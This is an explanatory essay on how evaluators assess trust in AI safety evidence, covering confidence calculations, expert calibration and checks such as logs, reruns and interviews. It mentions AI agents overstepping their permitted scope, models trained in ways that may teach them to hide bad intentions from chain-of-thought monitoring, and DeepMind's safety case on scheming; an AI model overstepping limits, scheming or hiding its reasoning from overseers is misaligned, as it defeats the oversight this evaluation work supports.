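Spending almost three hours on 29 pages is not obviously careless, and the report would have passed with a different threshold. But the warning is not an accusation against Green. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking whether such a person is competent and, if there is any problem, asking someone else to check the work. They treat the confidence values as starting points and look only at how much the result changes, partly to avoid the false precision of a figure like 73.3662625%. For the same reason, it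 would have been wiser to report that confidence fell by about two-thirds.

Sensitivity analysis can also show where more work would pay off. Hobbs and colleagues consider an algorithm supported by a set of tests and a formal proof. They are 90% confident that the tests are accurate, but think that accurate tests give the claim only 17% support. The proof would establish the claim completely, but nobody has checked it, so they are only 50% confident that it is correct. Either piece of evidence could support the claim alone. Ignoring any other reasons to believe the claim, their formula gives a combined confidence of

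1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17)(1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.58

Becoming certain that the tests are accurate would raise this figure only to 0.59, while an expert review that increased confidence in the proof to 90% would raise it to 0.92.

### Averages and weakest links

Many assessment schemes combine several scores into one, and the Eclipse Foundation's Trustable Software Framework does this by taking the mean. Suppose an evaluator scores the scope test at 0.95 for its tasks, 0.95 for its labels, 0.95 for its logging and 0.05 for its exclusions. The mean is 0.73, which looks fairly good. But if each score is the probability that its part is sound, and the result is sound only if all four parts are, the probability that the result is sound can't be higher than the lowest score, 0.05. If the parts are also independent, it is the product of the four scores, or about 0.04.

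Graydon and Holloway show how an average can hide a serious warning. They applied Yamamoto's method, which scores claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"), to a system with ten hazards. The evidence for controlling nine of the hazards is excellent. For the tenth, the only evidence is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks the hazard probably isn't under control. The system's safety score falls from 2 to 1.85, still close to the top of the scale. If the engineers describe the nine well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 1.25, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

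Evidential reasoning has a similar tendency. If three of the four answers about the hazard log were "absolutely" and the other was "definitely not", all with full confidence and equal weights, the method would assign 0.8 of the belief to "very high" and 0.2 to "very low". The distribution at least shows that there was a bad answer, which a mean does not.

An average is appropriate when the scores describe separate parts of the system's use. Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident that the agent keeps to its scope on routine tasks and 50% confident that it does so on tasks with a shared mailbox. If nine tasks in ten are routine and the rest involve a shared mailbox, the weighted mean of 90.5% is a reasonable measure of confidence for a random task. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted mean when the parts of an argument cover separate cases like these. When several pieces of evidence address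 the same concern by different methods, confidence in the conclusion can be higher than confidence in any single piece.

Multiplying the probabilities has drawbacks too. An argument that needs twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, has only a 0.36 probability of being sound. Adding up the doubts is safe even if the claims are related, but here it gives no assurance, because twenty doubts of 0.05 add up to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but no longer do so for general use, because the results are always very low near the top of a large argument and hardly depend on its content. They still find the calculations useful for drawing attention to weak claims.

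The least skilled or least honest person behind a test usually limits how far its results can be trusted. An excellent grader can't make up for an analyst who removes violations from the results. An evaluator who receives an average score for the people involved should therefore ask for the lowest individual score.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway doubt that evaluators should use such numbers at all to decide whether a critical system goes into service. They reviewed 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Six use evidential reasoning or related theories, and one is Yamamoto's weighted average. They reproduced the inventors' example where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the technique still gave sensible results.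 They found implausible results for nine of the 12. The other three had no published example that the two could reproduce or build on.

In one technique, confidence in a system's safety depends partly on confidence that its engineers have found all the hazards. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that all the hazards had been found from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though the 0.1% figure means that the engineers have almost certainly missed a hazard.

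They argue against Nair and colleagues by imagining two safety engineers who have proved hopelessly incompetent over many years. One compiles the hazard log and the other verifies it. A manager has documented that they work independently, and records show that they attended the workshops. There is also plenty of information about their competence, although all of it is unfavourable. An assessor could answer "absolutely" to all four questions, and the method would rate the log's trustworthiness as very high.

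A better checklist would fix the problem in this example, since the fault is in the questions, not the arithmetic. It would not address Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint that the inventors offer almost no evidence that their techniques give accurate answers. Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical support. One team tested its technique against the judgements of 31 master's students, but had also used those judgements to set the technique's parameters. Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation but had no data on accuracy. Thirteen agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments, and the other eight were neutral.

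Graydon and Holloway also worry that a number may be more misleading than an equally unsupported verbal judgement, because readers take precision as a sign of rigour. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They suggest testing whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether equivalent arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with lower scores have more accidents. The last test would be the most convincing and the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

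Bloomfield and Rushby reply that many of the counterexamples arise because the techniques use a number where an argument is needed. In Assurance 2.0, their own method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the evidence and each step of reasoning justify the claims that rest on them. They also look for defeaters and either resolve them or accept them as negligible risks. Only then do they calculate confidence. An argument in which the engineers have almost certainly missed some hazards would fail before the calculation. Their formula would also give a more sensible answer, because it multiplies by the confidence in the search for hazards. If assessors are 90% confident that the engineers have dealt with the hazards they listed, their confidence in safety is 89.9% when they are 99.9% confident in the search, and close to zero when they have almost no confidence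 in it.

They use the numbers to compare arguments, to decide where more evidence is worth gathering, and to find claims that assessors accepted with less certainty than the rest. They also point out that words can be dangerously vague. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. But they acknowledge that numbers can also do harm. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

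Bloomfield and Rushby's defence of averages is less convincing on one point. Graydon and Holloway object that the mean of two claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but rises to 90.9% if someone splits the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That may be true of test campaigns, but an engineer can divide one hazard into ten without weakening the evidence about any of them. The simpler answer is to divide the old claim's weight among the ten new ones, which keeps the mean at 72.5%.

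Putting soundness first is good advice, and it deals with the worst counterexamples. But Bloomfield and Rushby show only that their method handles a particular set of awkward cases, not that its figures are accurate, so they don't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The method also depends on the assessor to raise the right objections. The two incompetent engineers would go undetected if nobody asked about their history.

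The test of soundness is especially hard to pass when a source has no track record. Bloomfield and Rushby require that no credible new information would change the assessment, but almost anything an evaluator learned about an unknown team might change it. The evaluator can accept this ignorance as a residual doubt only if its risk is negligible. Under Bishop and colleagues' bound, even 5% doubt about a claim of one failure in 1,000 is far from negligible, unless something else limits the harm.

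Numbers are still useful for working out what follows from a doubt. The bound and the sensitivity analysis both do this, and they can change what an evaluator works on next even if they don't measure trust accurately. A rule that accepts any source with a trust score above 0.8 is much harder to defend. The person who estimated the score may also be poor at such estimates, which a calibration exercise could reveal.

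### What practitioners do

Most people who assess real safety cases seem to make little use of these calculations. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had written, reviewed or assessed such cases in industry. The methods the interviewees mentioned most often were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones.

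The practitioners also described barriers to assessing confidence more formally: the added work, inadequate guidance, results that are subjective and hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. Graydon and Holloway raised several of the same problems after reading the published techniques. They counted at least 51 elements that an assessor using Nair and colleagues' method would have to fill in for every piece of evidence cited, and a large safety case may cite evidence thousands of times.

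Diemert and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional networks, so they may be unusually familiar with certain methods. The interviews show what practitioners do and prefer, but not whether their judgements are right. Nobody has shown that peer review identifies unreliable sources better than a calculation does. The popularity of peer review is therefore a reason to expect that evaluators can use it, but only weak evidence that it identifies unreliable sources.

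Diemert and colleagues also describe a method between the two approaches, in which assessors count the defeaters they have resolved. An evaluator of the scope test might list ten doubts about the source, such as whether the analyst saw the labels before excluding runs, and find good answers to seven. The result is written 7|10 and is not a probability. This method requires no data about the team's past, and the evaluator can use the three open doubts to decide what to ask next. But the count treats every doubt as equally important, so a developer can improve it by adding trivial doubts and answering them. If one of the three open doubts is whether the 60 excluded runs contained violations, answering ten more doubts about the format of the report would raise the count to 17|20 without giving the evaluator any more information about the agent.

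## Testing the evaluator's own judgement

Evaluators rely on their own judgement when they list ten doubts about a team and accept the answers to seven, or when they put the probability that a grader is competent at 0.9. When there are no data about the team or grader, these judgements are only as reliable as the evaluator who makes them, and evaluators seldom find out how reliable their judgement is.

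### When expert judgement is valid

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews research from several disciplines to find out when expert judgements of safety risk are valid. Its focus is major accidents, which are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide. Qualifications and experience may lead people to treat someone as an expert, but they don't guarantee accurate forecasts. Rae and Alexander consider three advantages an expert might have: information that others lack, an understanding of what causes the outcome, and a general talent for forecasting.

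Extra information helps less than one might expect. In one cited experiment, insurance underwriters judged mortality risks of the kind they dealt with at work and did only slightly better than laypeople. When nobody knows the answer until after the estimate, experts do no better than laypeople but still give narrower ranges.

Understanding causes is more promising. An engineer can work out from a few physical laws whether a beam will hold. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only on well-understood local causes. In the scope test, an engineer's opinion that a file permission would have blocked a particular command deserves a lot of weight, much more than the same engineer's opinion that the agent will overstep on one task in 10,000.

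A large forecasting competition identified people who predicted world events unusually well. But many of the questions were about politics, so their success may reflect greater knowledge of current affairs rather than talent.

Experience builds expertise only if people learn whether their judgements were right. Engineers who assess safety-critical software rarely find out, because the required failure rates are too low to measure. Rae and Alexander think that an expert who gives a probability in such a case is really endorsing the design and the process behind it. An evaluator who is "95% confident" in a developer may be doing the same.

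### Asking for estimates and combining them

How someone asks for an estimate affects the answer. Experts give too much weight to whatever the question describes in detail, so a report with ten pages on file permissions and one paragraph on excluded runs will lead its readers to overweight file permissions. Letting experts look for information themselves helps. They also stay too close to the first number they see, which for a reader of the scope report is 0.43%. Asking for upper and lower bounds, instead of a best guess followed by a margin of error, reduces this effect. Practice questions with feedback reduce overconfidence. Breaking a question into parts has mixed results, since specialists can each answer the part they know, but the breakdown itself may be wrong.

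Using several experts is nearly always better than picking one, and a simple average works about as well as any other way of combining their estimates. Suppose the true violation rate is 2% and two evaluators estimate 1% and 4%. Their average is off by 0.5 percentage points, while the individual estimates are off by an average of 1.5 points. If they instead estimate 0.5% and 1%, both too low, averaging doesn't reduce the expected error compared with picking one at random, which is 1.25 points either way. Evaluators who have all read the same report may well err in the same direction.

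Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of processing expert opinions improve on this. In research on maritime accidents alone, more than thirty papers proposed Bayesian networks, and none showed that they made forecasts more accurate. Discussion may help because people can correct each other's mistakes, but groups tend to settle on the most confident member's view. It seems sensible for evaluators to write down their own estimates before discussing them, and to revise them afterwards.

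They know of no way to identify good risk forecasters except by past performance, and for rare accidents there is too little of it to judge. An evaluator can still be tested on related questions whose answers become known.

### Calibration

Suppose an evaluator assigns a 90% probability to each of 20 statements about developers, such as "the log of excluded runs is complete". If the evaluator is well calibrated, about 18 will prove true. If only 15 do, the evaluator is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated evaluator would find 15 or fewer to be true only about 4% of the time, assuming the statements are independent.

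If 70% of developers' claims hold up, an evaluator who says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good claim from a bad one. The Brier score is one measure that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell claims apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. The evaluator who always says 70% scores 0.21. A colleague who says 90% for half the claims and 50% for the other half, and is right about both rates, scores 0.17.

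The Trustable Software Framework requires assessors to be both expert and well calibrated. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Trustable Score* explains that people who don't know a subject will give honest scores close to 0.5, which add little. Experts can give more definite scores but tend to be overconfident. Assessors should stick to their own subject and do calibration exercises, in which they get structured feedback on their estimates. The foundation also suggests using statements that a test can verify. If no test is possible, assessors can check their old estimates against what happened, compare their estimates with other people's, or look for statistical anomalies in their scores.

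These methods are reasonable, though comparing estimates with colleagues won't reveal an error that everyone shares. Under the guidance, assessors should also ask themselves whether they are sufficiently calibrated, but overconfident people are poorly equipped to judge this.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s that measures experts' calibration and weights their opinions accordingly. Engineers and scientists have used his "classical model" to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets. Before giving their opinions on the real questions, the experts answer seed questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.

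For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them. The organisers compare these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s, over all N seed questions:

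T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p)

T is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two imaginary experts who each answered 20 seed questions.

| Expert | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | Statistical accuracy |
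|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Overconfident | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The organisers also score informativeness, which is higher for experts with narrower ranges. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the group as a whole the best combined score. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Even if the overconfident expert is twice as informative as the other, they get only about 1% of the total weight.

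### Does the weighting work?

In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that the researchers judged the results using Cooke's own formula and the same seed questions that had determined the weights. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and compare the two methods on the rest.

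The first such test, by Clemen, favoured Cooke's weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later tests with more data were more favourable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that the weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that they did better in 42 of 49. Cooke was testing his own method in both papers, but he has published the data, so others can check the results.

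The weighted groups did better because they gave narrower ranges. Their average statistical accuracy on the unused questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so the loss is modest, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues also compared point predictions. When they averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with Cooke's weights, and 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Equal weighting of the ranges therefore gave an error only about 13% larger than Cooke's weights did, so an evaluator without seed questions could get most of the improvement by weighting the experts' ranges equally.

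Experts almost certainly differ in this skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed a statistical test of their calibration on the seed questions at the 5% level. To find out whether luck could explain the differences, the researchers shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

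But the skill may not carry over to the questions that matter. Rae and Alexander describe an objection by Bolger and Rowe, who think performance on seed questions mostly reflects how well people express probabilities. A well-calibrated person with little knowledge of the subject could then outweigh a specialist who is more accurate but overconfident. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think it won't carry over. The shuffling test can't settle this, because it also uses only seed questions.

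Having too few seed questions is another problem. If the overconfident expert had answered 10 questions instead of 20, with the same proportions, the score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.006, which is no longer clear evidence of a fault. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. In a 2018 ice-sheet study that used 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated experts' weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the set.

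A set of seed questions may also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, considers questions whose answers share a common cause, such as the same economic indicator in several regions. One surprise can make an expert wrong about all of them. In his simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. He estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how he models the connections. Adding similar questions helps less and less, and if every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, they can never be worth more than about 15 independent questions.

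### Seed questions for AI evaluators

A short set of seed questions, needing far fewer than 1,546 answers, could reveal gross overconfidence, such as 90% ranges that contain the truth only half the time, even if it couldn't rank two good evaluators. The table suggests some seed questions for evaluators of agents.

| Seed question | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|
| How many of 60 planted violations will the grading model miss? | Days |
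| How many of the excluded runs will turn out to contain a violation? | Days, if the developer releases the transcripts |
| What violation rate will an outside tester find on 200 new tasks? | Weeks |
| What share of a benchmark's tasks will an audit find faulty? | Months |
| How many violations will customers report in the agent's first year? | A year or more |

The question about an outside tester is closest to the judgement an evaluator has to make about a developer. Evaluators could also state a probability that the result will replicate, if they first agree what counts as replication. For example, they might agree that a claimed rate below 1% replicates if the tester finds no more than four violations in the 200 new tasks.

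The best questions are about results that don't exist yet, since evaluators may remember a published audit or incident. They should also cover several developers and several kinds of fault, because ten questions about one grading model share the kind of common cause that worries Calleo.

Preparing the questions takes time. *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft*, by Goossens, Cooke and colleagues, reports that past studies used four to twenty experts and took between a month and a year of work in total. That is too much work to repeat for every decision about a new model. An institute could instead collect its evaluators' predictions during ordinary reviews and score them as the answers become known.

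Evaluators are slow to learn whether their most important judgements were right. An evaluator who reviews six developers a year needs more than three years to find out whether 20 whole reviews were right, and by then the developers may have replaced every system involved. Evaluators also learn little about the systems they reject, because customers never use them, so an evaluator who is far too strict may never find out. Even for an approved agent, a year without complaints may mean only that nobody noticed the violations.

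Quick questions avoid the delay but test a narrower skill. An evaluator who predicts very well what a grading model will miss may still misjudge whether a company's managers would hide a bad result. A good score on seed questions is therefore a much stronger reason to trust the evaluator's probabilities about similar technical matters than their opinion of the company.

Seed questions take much less effort when the assessors are language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes an experiment that used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. With five seed questions per subject, the combined answers were right 85.85% of the time, slightly worse than the 86.52% from another weighting method. With fifty, Cooke's weights reached 87.42% and scored higher than the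 other method. However, the benchmark has an answer key, and there is usually no such key for checking an evaluator's opinion of a developer.

### How Dutch regulators read a dossier

Evaluators also form impressions that they never quantify. An ethnographer observed this at the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, which assesses medicines for the Netherlands and the European Union. Over 11 months she attended its meetings, followed two medicines through several rounds of assessment, took notes on about 40 in all, and conducted eight interviews. European regulators, unlike the FDA, don't routinely reanalyse a company's raw data. The Dutch assessors knew that they therefore depended on a dossier the company had written to win approval.

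Assessors became more sceptical of a whole dossier when parts of it were untidy or evasive. One recalled a set of analyses so messy that the team began to doubt all the others. Another said a company's short, unsatisfactory answers had given her a "gut feeling" and made her want to examine the whole dossier more closely. In another case, a company charted how some of a medicine's effects varied between groups of patients but left out the chart for another effect. Two assessors found the figures in supplementary tables and suspected the company had omitted the chart because it looked bad. A colleague thought the medicine's effect was clear and didn't see what else they needed to know.

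The assessors' experience of earlier cases also affected what they scrutinised. When a small study reported a larger effect than bigger studies of similar medicines had found, they looked for flaws. Experience could also reassure them. Another medicine's trial showed slightly more cases of a serious side effect, and a regulator from another country wanted to raise this as a major objection. A Dutch assessor who had reviewed the same medicine for a different use remembered no such problem. He thought the difference might be due to chance and advised his colleagues to encourage the other regulator to raise a milder objection. He may have been right, but his memory of the earlier review would have misled him if the new patients were more vulnerable.

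The study shows how experienced assessors decide where to look. But it concentrated on difficult cases and didn't measure whether suspicion led them to more real faults.

### Sound inference or halo effect?

An evaluator can reasonably distrust the rest of an untidy dossier. Suppose half of all teams are careful, and 20% of careful teams and 60% of careless ones submit an untidy dossier. An untidy dossier then lowers the probability that a team is careful from 50% to 25%, and a tidy one raises it to 67%. Evasive answers may be stronger evidence than poor layout, because a company with a good answer usually gains by giving it.

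An error in one part of the evidence is a reason to doubt another part only if the two could share a cause. If the analyst who mislabelled three columns also decided which runs to exclude, the mislabelling is a reason to check the exclusions. An evaluator who doubts the exclusions because someone in the communications department made spelling mistakes in the introduction is showing a halo effect, in which an impression of one feature influences the judgement of unrelated ones.

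Teams can exploit this effect with polished writing. If AI tools make every team's dossier look tidy, tidiness no longer separates careful teams from careless ones, and the 67% falls back to 50%. Evaluators who still relax when they read a well-organised document will then trust careless teams too much. This is more dangerous than unfairly suspecting an untidy dossier, which mostly wastes time, because evaluators may skip the checks that would have exposed a polished one. Industrial Bio-Test's reports, for example, looked rigorous for years.

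An institute could test whether presentation affects how well its own staff scrutinise evidence. It could take an old dossier, plant the same ten errors in a polished version and an untidy one, and randomly assign evaluators to one version or the other. If those with the polished version found fewer errors, the institute would know that presentation was influencing them. It could then have staff randomly select some items to check, before anyone reads the developer's account.

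### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have tried to judge sources separately from the information they provide. Sources and Methods, a blog about intelligence analysis, describes a system that gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the accuracy of its information. A 1 means other evidence confirms the information, a 5 means it is improbable, and a 6 means nobody can judge whether it is true. A developer with a good record might get a B, while its violation rate of 0.43% gets a 6 because no outsider has checked it. A reader who saw B-6 would know that the evaluator trusts the company but has not verified the result.

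The blog concludes that the system didn't work. It cites *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), which reports experiments for the US Army on how people understand the two scales. Keeping the scales separate is harder than it sounds. When evaluators have no other evidence about a report, they may be tempted to grade the information by its source, so that information from a B source automatically gets a 2.

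Someone who later reads the two grades as separate evidence will count the source twice. In the earlier model, a favourable report from a half-trusted source could raise an undecided evaluator's belief from 0.5 to 0.75. If the evaluator grades the information as probably true for that reason alone, and a colleague treats this grade as independent confirmation of the same strength, the colleague's belief rises to 0.90 without any new evidence.

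Some links between the grades are justified, because an implausible report is a reason to doubt its source. If the evaluator in this example had given the system only a 10% chance of being safe, a "safe" report should lower the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 17%. The evaluator should record the reason for each grade. One person could grade the source before seeing the result, and another could grade the result using only other evidence, such as raw logs or an outside test. If there is no other evidence, the result should be graded 6.

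Letter grades and words are also hard to check afterwards. *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973) recommended numerical probabilities, partly because they are more precise than words and partly because they can be scored. An evaluator who gave a developer a B two years ago can't easily tell whether the grade was right, but one who gave an 80% chance that an outside tester would confirm the developer's result can compare that forecast, and others like it, with what the testers found.

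## What the evaluator can check or demand when trust is low

If the evaluator of the scope test puts only a 60% chance on an outside tester confirming the developer's result, that is a reason to get more evidence or accept a smaller claim, but it doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. The table lists eight possible responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | Link of the chain it tests | Doubt it leaves |
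|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing record | The step the record covers, such as the exclusions | Whether the record is true and complete |
| Interview staff separately | How people really designed, labelled and excluded | Honest mistakes that everyone shares |
| Inspect the raw logs | Counting, exclusion and reporting | Whether the logs captured everything the agent did |
| Re-grade a random sample | Labelling | Rare violations outside the sample |
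| Rerun the test | Running the test, and the version of the agent | Whether the tasks gave the agent a reason to overstep |
| Commission independent evidence | The whole chain, by building a second one | The new tester's own errors and interests |
| Narrow the claim | None, but the evidence has less to support | Whether customers will stay within the limits |
| Refuse the claim | None | Whether the system was safe after all |

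The first response takes only an email. Refusal also takes the evaluator little work, but it may stop the developer's launch and deprive its customers of a useful product. The evaluator doesn't need to go through the list in order. If the doubt is about the tasks, re-grading the transcripts or rerunning the same tasks can't settle it, so the evaluator should commission new tasks straight away.

The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors, ties the rigour of an assessment to how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. Assessors shouldn't take the estimate of harm from the safety case itself, because a case with major errors may put the risk far too low, and a light check would then miss the errors. Assessors have reason to be more rigorous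 if the developer has a history of weak safety cases, little experience of similar systems (because people make mistakes with unfamiliar work) or a great deal of experience (because they become complacent). If a safety case lacks the detail that the assessor planned to check, the Working Group counts this as a weakness in the case, not a reason to check less.

### Questions and interviews

Even when a developer might mislead an evaluator, asking it a specific question can make honest staff recheck their claims. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review its report on sabotage risk, the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent the company an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and Anthropic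 had to say whether it could confirm each one and why.

Some of the assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Staff read it for signs of bad intentions, but training that penalises such signs may teach the model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

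METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI a few months earlier, and wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence in the results for GPT-5. A written answer to a precise question is worth more than a general assurance because it is easier to prove false later. METR also asked the company Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read its answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

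METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted the company, interviewing one person at random would have a 20% chance of reaching at least one of them, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, which is why Britain's nuclear inspectors prefer to invite particular people.

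In the scope test, the evaluator could ask a grader and the analyst separately how staff decided on the 60 exclusions. The evaluator can also test whether people understand their own evidence. Barrett and colleagues proposed tests of whether decision-makers can explain a safety case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, but had not yet tried them on anyone. The evaluator might ask the analyst to predict the violation rate if staff restored the excluded runs, and to name a finding that would make the analyst withdraw the result.

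Separate interviews are most useful where staff may have felt pressure to agree. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey that Anthropic used to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to replacing an entry-level researcher. In the final results, none of the 16 employees thought it could do so within three months, even with better supporting software. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after someone followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. An outsider could ask those five, without a manager present, why they changed their answers.

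### Logs, samples and reruns

Raw logs can show what a summary missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the filters and the record of flagged messages. Anthropic therefore had to go back to the raw transcripts and search them with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

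If 30 of 378 transcripts are checked and all are clean, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be bad at the 95% confidence level. This matters because Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The search also relied on Claude to flag the right transcripts, and Anthropic was checking itself.

Re-grading a sample has the same limit. Graders passed 936 of the 940 runs in the scope test. If an outsider re-grades a random 200 of those 936 and finds no missed violations, the other 736 could still contain up to 12 at the 95% confidence level, which would raise the violation rate from 0.43% to 1.7%. To be equally confident that the rate among the 940 is below 1%, the outsider would have to re-grade about 370 transcripts and find no missed violations. Re-grading all 936 may be simpler if the transcripts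 are short.

In a rerun, the evaluator gives the same tasks to the copy of the agent that customers will get. This tests whether the developer used the right version and a sound environment. It can detect only large differences in the violation rate, because counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If the first 940 runs contained four violations and the next 940 contain ten, the difference could easily be luck. The evaluator would need to see about 12 in the second set to conclude, at the 5% level, that its rate was higher. But if the developer had tested the agent with an extra filter, and the agent without it oversteps on one task in twenty, a rerun would quickly reveal the difference.

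### New evidence, smaller claims and refusal

Independent evidence means someone outside the developer writes new tasks, runs them and grades the results. Nuclear regulators require a second, different line of evidence of this kind even when they trust the first. If the tasks resemble real use and the graders miss nothing, about 300 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 would show that it is below 0.1%. If the outside tester borrows the developer's templates or grading model to save money, any faults in them will also affect the new evidence.

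The evaluator can avoid some of this work by accepting a narrower claim. They might accept only that one version of the agent keeps to its scope on routine file work, for three months, with no access to shared mailboxes. This claim needs less evidence, and permissions that the customer controls can limit the harm if it is false. However, somebody then has to check that customers stay within these limits, and the developer may advertise the evaluator's approval without mentioning the limits.

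An evaluator who refuses a claim should say which record or test would make them reconsider. This puts the burden of supplying it on the developer, as EPA did with the companies that had relied on Industrial Bio-Test. The effect of a refusal also depends on the evaluator's authority. A regulator may be able to stop a sale, while an outside reviewer without legal powers can only decline to endorse the claim.

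### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

An evaluator who can't get answers has to do more of the work alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this kind. Google DeepMind argues in its safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness (some knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human to do so. DeepMind cites tests as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

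Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

The reviewers had no description of the system, so they couldn't tell whether the safety case covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and filters. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also had no record of the hazards DeepMind had identified, no analysis of how serious a failure would be and no definition of severe harm in the safety case. They couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a deployment or whether DeepMind meant it only as research.

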